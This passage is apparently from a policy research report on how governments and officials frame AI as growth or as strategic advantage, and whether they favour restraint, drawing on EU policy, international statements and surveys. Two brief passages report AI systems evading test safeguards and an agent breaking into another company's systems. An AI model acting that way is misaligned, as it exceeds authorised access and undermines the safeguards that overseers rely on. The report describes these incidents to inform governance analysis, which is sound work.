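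Outsiders would have trouble noticing if this changed. An earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, described a Chinese "push toward AGI" and warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese research in enough detail. But a larger supply of chips would partly test whether Beijing's talk of growth reflects a real preference or a shortage of chips. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, according to a press report that Chan cites. Spreading the new chips among factories, hospitals and many competing companies would suggest a real preference for growth, while concentrating them in one or two laboratories to train the largest possible models would point to the shortage.

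## How officials in Europe and other countries describe AI

China's shortage of chips may help explain why its government talks more about adoption than about AGI. Almost every other country has an even smaller chance of building the most advanced AI first. Their governments disagree about strict limits, so weakness alone does not make governments favour restraint. The leaders of Norway, Germany and Kenya have called for mandatory testing, while India's official guidelines give innovation priority over restraint.

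A country gives up little by demanding limits that would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, so such demands are weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own AI.

### Growth and social problems in early AI policy

*Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges* (Ulnicane, 2022) examines 49 policy documents from the European Union and the United States, dating from 2016 to 2018 and written by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. It compares the purpose each document gives to AI with two standard justifications for technology policy: economic growth and competitiveness, and solving social problems such as disease, poverty and climate change.

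She had planned to study a controversy between the two goals but found none. The documents mention both side by side, with almost no discussion of whether they are compatible. They also tend to present AI as a simple fix for problems that need political and economic changes too. A policy aimed at social problems was therefore not necessarily cautious.

Ulnicane's economic category is broader than the growth frame because it includes competition in which one country wins and others fall behind. For example, the European Commission warned in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train". Fear of a technology gap, first with the United States, then with Japan and recently with China, has driven European technology policy since the 1960s. A European official who worries about lagging in AI may therefore be repeating a familiar argument for research funding, without expecting anyone to gain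 lasting dominance.

The documents tended to present regulation as a threat to competitiveness. The Commission was the main exception, describing a solid ethical and legal framework as a European strength in global competition. But a government that accepts rules because they help it compete has a reason to relax them if it decides they no longer help.

Ulnicane looked for features the documents shared and did not report how often each justification appeared, so her study cannot show which one dominated or how far Europe differed from the United States. The documents also date from about four or more years before ChatGPT, when few officials had to think about AGI.

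### The European Union's move from risk to sovereignty

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI largely as a source of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that selects job applicants. Most other uses face few new rules, and military ones are exempt.

The Act also covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The dangers listed in the Act's preamble include loss of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. European law therefore treats AI that builds better AI as a hazard for the developer to manage, while those who describe AI as a strategic advantage see it as how a country wins. The Act sets no limit on capability, however, so a developer that manages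 the risks may build as powerful a model as it likes.

From early 2025 the Commission put more emphasis on competition. At a summit in Paris that February, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs". That month the Commission also announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Spending plans grew too, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The EU plans to invest €20 billion in very large AI computing centres and to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. France plans €109 billion of AI infrastructure, which it presents as a response to Stargate, the American project to build data centres for OpenAI.

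European officials often justify such spending by appealing to "technological sovereignty", the ability to use and control a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Supporters of this idea share the fear of domination found in the advantage frame, but they don't aim to dominate others. They can also be concerned about safety. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make the safety of the most advanced AI its main priority when it leads Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The region's ministers also adopted a joint statement about their overreliance on a few digital providers.

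The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, arguing that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The main duties for developers of the most capable models had already begun in August 2025, and the proposal did not postpone them.

The Commission proposed to loosen the rules on using AI but keep the rules on building the most powerful models. This fits the view of AI as economic growth, in which slow adoption is the greater loss. Europe's weak position in building AI would explain the choice equally well, because most developers of the most capable models on the European market are American, and European companies therefore bear little of the burden of the rules that remain.

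### How seriously European officials take AGI

Von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it as soon as 2026, Negele and colleagues report. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission likewise anticipates that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI.

In a study first published by RAND Europe in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026, Negele and colleagues conclude that European institutions do not match this language. They judged awareness mainly by which bodies follow AI progress and what resources those bodies have. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, started with €46 million. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million (about €113 million), and the government later pledged another £240 million. The AI Office has no mandate for defence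 or national security. France was the only member state with its own AI safety institute.

An official who really expected human-level AI within a year would presumably want more people watching for it. The small budget suggests that von der Leyen's forecast had little effect on planning, although EU hiring rules also make it hard for the AI Office to recruit quickly. The review may also have missed French and German documents that show more awareness, because its core covers only publications in English.

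The study also shows that taking AGI seriously can lead to concern about falling behind. It describes AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and warns that Europe cannot treat it as "a mere regulatory challenge". It estimates that European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. In the study's figures, which cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, the EU has about 5% of computing power, compared with 75% for the United States and 14% for China. The study warns that the gap could widen once leading models automate AI research.

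They call racing a policy choice and do not conclude that Europe should simply race. They ask the Commission to order a report on how Europe can gain from AGI, stay sovereign and help keep the world stable. But much of their concern is with the computing power, capital and talent Europe would need to catch up. A belief in self-improving AI can therefore lead a trailing region towards more development as well as more caution.

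In *The Great AI Game*, a study for an Austrian institute in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that being first matters for the United States and China, but that other states should not aim to catch up because they can get good enough AI without building the best models. Open models usually come close to the leading ones within months. Since almost no state can control the whole supply chain, he argues that these states should choose carefully whom to depend on and on what terms.

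If he is right, coming second matters less, so most countries would give up less by restraining AI. But open models that help Austria catch up would presumably help China too. If the gap closes within months for everyone, the superpowers should also gain less from being first than he assumes. He acknowledges that the pattern may not last, because leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models.

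### Britain, India, the Emirates, Japan and Russia

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a plan for growth, and the government says it wants the country to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". A month later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Negele and colleagues suggest that Britain's expertise in testing may have helped it get access to leading American models and negotiate £31 billion of investment. Safety work can therefore bring influence and money to a country that trails in AI, which gives a government focused on growth a reason to support it.

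In December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of the British Parliament backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne, who compared the danger of superintelligence with that of nuclear war. Like supporters of a race to build superintelligence, these legislators expect it to be immensely powerful, but they see that power as a reason to restrain it.

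According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of AI's potential to transform cancer and dementia treatment, but also stressed the need to be "clear eyed" about its risks. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

India's government released AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 with seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". Other things being equal, the guidelines prefer responsible innovation to caution. India does not reject all limits, since safety is another of the principles, but the guidelines are a clear example of the growth frame working against restraint. India hopes to use AI to reach hundreds of millions of poor people, so its officials may see delay as the greater danger.

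The United Arab Emirates (UAE) aims in its national strategy to become a world leader in AI by 2031. Negele and colleagues describe its investment in computing as a way to reduce its dependence on oil. They repeat reports that several of its leaders, including Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, are "true believers" in AGI. The country is planning a huge data-centre site in Abu Dhabi, and an agreement with the United States could let it import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, it must invest in American data centres on a similar scale and align its security standards with American ones. The UAE has therefore gained a place in AI development by accepting dependence on the United States, the leading country in the field.

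Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025, and its government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The law sets no fines and relies mostly on companies' cooperation. Japan's approach resembles the growth frame in favoring adoption, and its restraints are very mild.

Russia's national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, names public welfare, national security and a leading position in the world among its goals. In 2017, Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", one of the best-known descriptions of AI as a strategic advantage. He added that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. When a country is far behind in AI, its talk of dominance can also be a warning that another country might dominate.

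### Joint calls for control

In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, together with von der Leyen, signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They begin with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies, then cite recent cases in which AI systems evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They ask for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, shared reports of serious incidents, and study of a new international institution. The institution would set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

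Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the next day that 21 countries had signed the call, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

France organised its own statement, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on 9 November. It too opens by presenting AI as a source of growth. The signatories call AI an unprecedented driver of progress and say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", but they also name loss of control among the risks. Developers promise mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promise to protect whistleblowers, and all sides promise to share information about serious incidents.

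In other respects the Paris Call is weaker than the September statement. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or common level of danger at which a company must stop. They also leave out the September statement's idea of convening states when AI crosses a threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement.

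One likely reason for the difference is that companies signed the Paris Call, while the September statement needed the agreement of political leaders only. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Call, but Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but did not sign. Stanciuc initially counted six countries and ten companies. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies.

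The table compares some of the countries that signed each statement when it appeared.

| | September call for mandatory testing | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Germany, Kenya, Singapore, the UAE | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | Did not sign | Signed |
| China, India, Russia, the United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

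At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

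Guterres describes AI as a danger rather than a contest that someone should win. In September he had listed runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also dismissed isolated, voluntary pauses that cannot be verified. His position is close to the conclusion of the formal models, in which a state that expects its rival to race usually races too. But he cannot make any country accept verification, and his deadline depends on governments that have not signed even the milder statements.

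Poorer countries at the Barbados summit wanted access to AI as well as control over it. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. She also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. If those leading in AI slowed down while others gained computing power, the gap between them would shrink, so a government could support both proposals however dangerous it thought AI was.

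### Whether countries want limits because they are behind

The leaders' own explanation for the September call, that AI systems had recently escaped safeguards, accounts for its timing better than the fact that their countries were behind in AI, because they had been behind for years. Being behind also does not explain which countries signed. Britain, France, Japan and India all trail the United States and China, yet none of them signed the call when it appeared.

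A country's willingness to restrain AI may depend more on what it would have to give up than on its rank. During the negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed self-regulation. France had Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which was then trying to compete with OpenAI. Aleph Alpha later gave up that effort, and in 2026 Germany signed the call for mandatory testing while France did not. Germany had also changed its government by then, so the comparison is only suggestive. Canada is a counterexample because it signed both statements even though its own developer, Cohere, builds large models.

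A government that trails in AI may resist limits while it still hopes to catch up, and favour them once it has stopped trying. In the moratorium model, the laggard is less willing than the leader to pause because it can still hope to win by cutting corners. A country with no chance of winning gives up nothing by calling for a pause, and a pause would spare it a danger that others would have created.

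How leaders describe AI does not neatly predict their willingness to restrain it either. Norway's leaders and India's both describe AI as a source of growth, but they differ about mandatory testing. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and in the formal models that can matter as much as the size of the prize. The evidence for this is thin, because leaders also sign statements for diplomatic reasons. Norway and Finland head the list of signatories to the September call, and four of the other 18 countries are their Nordic and Baltic neighbours.

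Stronger evidence would come from a trailing country that limited something it owns. Neither joint statement mentions chips, chipmaking machines or data centres. The Netherlands, which signed both, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the UAE has data centres. Either country could refuse to supply developers that skipped safety tests, but it would lose business.

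Britain may face a similar choice in 2027, because Burnham wants to use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is based in London, so a binding limit on the most advanced models would affect jobs and investment in Britain as well as companies in California and China.

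## What surveys of officials and experts find

Officials can be franker in anonymous surveys than in speeches and signed statements, because they don't have to clear their answers with a superior or a foreign government. In recent surveys, many people who expect very powerful AI soon also want limits on it. There is much less evidence that this expectation makes them want limits. The most popular limits are on how governments use AI, and few of them would stop developers from making it more capable.

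### American national security practitioners

The most relevant survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience there. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Almost half of those with government experience had worked at the Pentagon.

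IST invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each person $150. This method reaches busy, senior people, but the resulting sample cannot represent the whole national security establishment. About 85% of the respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue.

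The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported and partnered in the survey. There is no sign that the institute influenced the answers. The greater worry is that people who share its concerns may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions.

Most respondents expect AGI soon. IST defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 63% expected them by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The median estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence was about five years, although twenty respondents said superintelligence would never follow. Most of these practitioners therefore disagree with White House advisers such as Sriram Krishnan, who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. The argument for dominance also assumes that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead, and IST's published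 findings do not show how many respondents believe this.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026), a record of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili calls respondents "very confident" that this will happen. The median does not support that, since at least half of respondents thought it more likely not to happen.

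Respondents also thought catastrophe much less likely than loss of control. Only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them may have taken loss of control to mean something milder, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. The survey closed just before the public learned of such a case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

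### How much risk respondents would accept

IST also asked what chance of catastrophe respondents would accept in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. This resembles the threshold for restraint in the formal models. About 35% would accept only a chance below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

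We can't tell from the risk someone would accept, whether 20% or under 1%, if they see AI as a strategic advantage or as a source of growth. In the models, people accept more risk for a larger prize, but a person may set a low limit because they think the prize is small, because they think the catastrophe would be terrible, or because they believe nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. IST also combined economic and strategic benefits in one question. Separate questions could have shown whether people would accept more danger for military dominance than for economic growth.

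The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 22 chose a lower one, and nine chose the same range for both, so those nine could be on either side of their limit. IST writes in several places that most respondents put the risk above their limit, but only the 25 or so clearly did, which is 45% of the 56 and less than a quarter of all respondents.

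Even so, a remarkable number of people with careers in national security think their country may be running an unacceptable risk. They might not support a unilateral halt, since they may expect China to continue.

### Limits on use and limits on development

In a foreword to the survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety is "already tilted toward caution", but the tilt is slight. When IST asked about the trade-off between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. The gap of three percentage points is about three people. The difference in how strongly people felt is clearer, since 12% would strongly prioritize safety and only 2% would strongly prioritize speed.

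Respondents were more reluctant about AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. When IST asked which combination of purpose and autonomy developers should prioritize, only 10% chose this one, while 28% chose general-purpose systems with low autonomy, 28% chose narrow systems with high autonomy, and 22% chose narrow systems with low autonomy. People who frame AI as strategic advantage expect it to take over AI research, and a system that did so would probably need to be both general and highly autonomous. Most respondents therefore would not prioritize the kind of system that competitors in a race to superintelligence would be trying to build, though this is much weaker than wanting to ban it.

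The table shows how support varies with the limit in question.

| Limit or preference | Share in favour | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% | Whole sample |
| Oversight before AI agents reach advanced hacking abilities | 85% | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% | Whole sample |
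| The United States should seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% | Whole sample |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorization | 56% | Whole sample |
| Safety should come before speed in AI development | 32% | Whole sample |

The questions took different forms, so small differences mean little, but support is far higher for keeping AI away from nuclear decisions than for slowing its development. A country that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons gives up very little in a race, because it can still build the most capable AI in the world, whereas a slowdown would set it back in building that AI.

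Support for early oversight of hacking abilities was high, but by the respondents' own account, it was already too late to establish oversight before AI agents had some of these abilities. Of the 42 people in the cybersecurity part of the survey, 92% thought that agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought that agents could match human experts at certain tasks.

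Respondents had the most confidence in testing and evaluation, the mildest kind of restraint, which 74% rated four or five out of five for reducing catastrophic risk. International coordination ranked last. Yet only 10% opposed arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Many respondents evidently want the United States to attempt agreements that they doubt will reduce the risk much.

### Why belief in powerful AI can go with caution

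In IST's survey, 80% of respondents expect AGI by 2035 and only 29% lean towards speed over safety, so at least half expect AGI by then without favouring speed. Expecting AGI therefore does not necessarily lead people to support racing for it. One explanation, familiar from the formal models, is that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

People in national security also have a professional reason for caution, because a weapon is useful to a commander only if the commander can control it. When respondents ranked the risks of military AI, decisions that move too fast for human command came first overall, with 62% putting them in their top three. Enemy AI eroding American technological superiority came third. An officer who gives no weight to humanity's long-term future can therefore still want limits on AI for military reasons.

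Rivalry can be another reason for restraint. About 54% of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce the risk. An agreement with a rival is more valuable when the contest is likely to become dangerous, although it may also be harder to reach.

These averages hide wide disagreement in the written answers. One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so limited innovation, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if it meant less capable AI. Another thought the decisive competition would be over whose models become the "default infrastructure" for other governments, which is close to David Sacks's idea of winning. A vocal minority did not think AGI was a useful idea for policy and suspected companies of promoting it to attract investment.

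Many of the same people also described AI as a source of growth. After spending most of an hour on weapons, hacking and loss of control, they were asked what AI could offer humanity. More than half mentioned health, and over a quarter mentioned material abundance or relief from work. Their answers suggest that the same official may use either frame depending on the question, so the two frames don't always represent rival camps.

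Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report each answer separately and do not test whether people who expect AGI sooner are more cautious. The figures therefore show that the two opinions often go together in this group, but not that one leads to the other.

### Who will be able to build advanced AI

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world how AI will change international politics by 2035. It published the results on 30 July 2026 in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The published questions do not mention the growth and advantage frames, but one measures a belief on which the frames partly depend. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how concentrated they expected the ability to build frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) to be in 2035.

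About 46% expected this ability to remain with two or three actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% chose a middle score, from 40 to 60. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests a technical reason for the split. The first group probably expects larger models and more computing power to keep producing better AI, which would leave the field to those who can afford it. The second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI small and cheap.

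Lasting dominance is possible only if few others can build equally good AI, so people who see AI as a strategic advantage should mostly belong to the first group. But people in that group need not see AI this way. Even the concentrated end of the scale had two or three actors, and if those include both the United States and China, neither dominates. Someone may also expect just three companies to build the best models and still think of AI as a new kind of electricity, since a country can benefit from electricity without making its own turbines.

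Experts who expect the technology to spread may not expect the gains to be shared. In the same survey, 68% thought that productivity gains from AI would go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread while the gains stayed concentrated. The 54% who expected that ability to spread are therefore not a measure of how many experts hold the growth frame.

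More than 80% of the experts the council surveyed thought that AI governance would be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. The council asked mostly for predictions, so its results do not show how many experts want restraint. Such pessimism can weaken restraint even among those who want it, because an adviser who expects governance to fail would have trouble recommending that their country trust a rival to hold back.

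More than 70% of the experts thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. The experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement. But 43% thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests these experts were thinking of nuclear treaties, which limit how many countries may have the weapons. A government without advanced AI could agree that the technology is dangerous and still oppose a treaty that permanently reserved it for others.

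### Whether expectations predict support for regulation

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how what people expect from AI relates to what they want done about it. It reports answers from 524 elected local officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023, after it. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples from counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Those who replied may still differ from those who did not, but the sample is a better cross-section than a think tank can get from its own contacts.

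Of the officials, 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely between 2025 and 2050, while 38% expected it to make the American economy grow and 24% expected it to make the economy shrink. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, increasing from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

Hatz and colleagues combined the expected effects of AI into several indices, such as one for all harms and one for all benefits. No index had a statistically significant relationship with support for regulation once they had accounted for party, age, education and other characteristics. For example, one step up a five-point scale of support for regulation went with an increase of only about 0.05 points in expected harm to the local community, on a scale from −2 to 2.

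Party predicted support for regulation much better. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most questions, but Democrats were considerably more willing to regulate it. Officials' general opinions of government may therefore matter more than what they think AI will do.

This is some of the best evidence against a simple link between description and restraint, but it does not rule one out. The indices mix very different effects, and the harms index combines the risk of war with harms such as misinformation and surveillance. About a quarter of officials answered "don't know" on great-power war, and the main analysis counts them as neutral. "Regulation" could mean anything from privacy rules to a halt. A firm belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world might affect support for a halt even if general optimism does not affect support for regulation.

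The change between the two years is also hard to explain by expectations alone. In the main analysis, officials' predictions about particular effects, such as jobs or war, did not change significantly. Their overall outlook did worsen, and the share expecting AI to harm the country by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. But CivicPulse questioned different people each year, so its surveys can't show whether the officials who became more pessimistic were the same ones who came to support regulation. Officials may simply have started thinking about AI once it was in the news.

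Most of these officials had little to do with national policy, and 57% thought their own government was unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. People who would bear the consequences of a slowdown, such as lost investment or a weaker military, might connect their expectations to their policies more carefully.

### Students at China's leading universities

The evidence here includes no Chinese counterpart of the IST survey, but it does include a survey of students who may one day hold such jobs. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through online platforms open only to members of each university and paid them small sums.

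Most of the students were optimistic about AI and also wanted the state to regulate it. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it, so at least 65% held both opinions. Only 17% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so most of those who wanted regulation did not have this worry.

The students were much less enthusiastic about stricter limits. When Corvino and Li asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, 43% opposed it and 35% supported it. This resembles the Chinese government's policy of regulating products without limiting AI capability. Support for a pause was still surprisingly high, given how few students were worried about a threat to humanity. At least half of the supporters did not express that worry, so they must have had other reasons. The AI risk that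 students most often chose first was surveillance and loss of privacy.

Sixty-one percent of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both this answer and the support for regulation match the government's position, and students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have chosen the politically safe answer. Such caution is less likely to explain why a third of students wanted to pause a technology that Beijing promotes.

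The questions about regulation were nearly the same in this survey and the one of American local officials, and support was 85% among the Chinese students and 74% among the Americans in 2023. These figures don't show that Chinese elites are keener on regulation, because the Americans were mostly much older, held elected office and answered a year earlier, and their national government had shown less interest in regulating AI. A fair comparison would require identical questions for people in similar positions, such as defence officials in both countries, and some assurance that the Chinese officials could answer freely.

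### Legislators and conduct in office

Surveys of national legislators have mostly asked about things other than restraining AI. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British members of parliament for Appraise, an AI policy network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. According to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), hardly any thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI. A legislator with those doubts might reject a new rule because nobody seems able to enforce it, without denying that AI is dangerous.

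*New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57% of US congressional aides surveyed wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. Aides who gave this answer could want either strict rules or very light ones, because it concerns only who should regulate.

The nearest substitute for a survey of members of Congress is an analysis of their public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, used Anthropic's model Claude to find and score these statements. It found roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties, and no substantial statements from 151 others. Most members who talk about AI talk about China, and the most conservative members are more likely than the most progressive ones to talk only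 about China. The analysis classes Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, as serious about both AGI and safety.

Roughly 20 members is under 4% of Congress, whereas 80% of IST's respondents expect AGI by 2035. Much of this gap may exist because IST surveyed people who work on AI. Some legislators may also believe more than they say, since politicians risk sounding foolish when they warn voters about superintelligence but not when they warn them about China.

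Even the way a legislator chooses to describe AI is a poor predictor of their votes. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that members of both parties cite the race with China to support very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, for example, warned that China's new coal-fired power plants had put the United States "on the precipice of losing the AI race".

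Officials in the executive branch have less freedom to act on their opinions. An anonymous respondent can prefer safety to speed without consequences, but a serving officer has to follow the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which treats slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. IST's figures also combine serving officials with former ones, who no longer make these decisions. Shanahan and Reiner describe the gap between officials' judgment and their actions as the finding that underlies all the others.

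Officials are most likely to act on these opinions when a limit requires them to give up little. In July 2026, as the survey closed, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, almost the same limit that 96% of respondents supported. The committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

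## What experiments and polls with varied wording find

An ordinary survey can't show whether describing AI as a contest makes people less willing to restrain it, because someone who already distrusts China may both like that description and oppose limits. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions and then ask everyone the same policy questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for what they read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the description caused the difference.

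Few researchers have done this with AI, and most of them have recruited members of the public, who are easier to reach than officials.

### Messages about an arms race

The most direct test dates from January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The control group read nothing more.

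A second group also read that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China. This message quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official warned of China's "21st Century Manhattan Project". A third group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and that Elon Musk thought competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read the same warning about uncontrolled weapons, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking also feared a catastrophe, but he thought researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

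All four groups then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives rounded figures from *Appendix B* of the same survey report. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

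| Message | More military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Danger of an arms race | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the message about the danger of an arms race clearly changed opinion. It reduced the share who agreed with military investment by only three percentage points and raised the share who disagreed by six. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% reduction in agreement, but that figure evidently describes the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), which the published answers imply fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4. The percentage is large because the control group's average was already close to zero.

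Even this result is fragile. The experiment compared three messages with a control group on two questions, making six comparisons. If no message had any effect, six independent comparisons would still have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrolled weapons but had no visible effect. Musk's talk of a world war may have frightened people, Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them, or the difference may be due to chance.

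The message about staying ahead of China did not increase support for military investment. This is only weak evidence that the advantage frame has no effect, because the control group had also just read about an arms race, though less than the group that saw the message. None of the messages presented AI as a source of growth.

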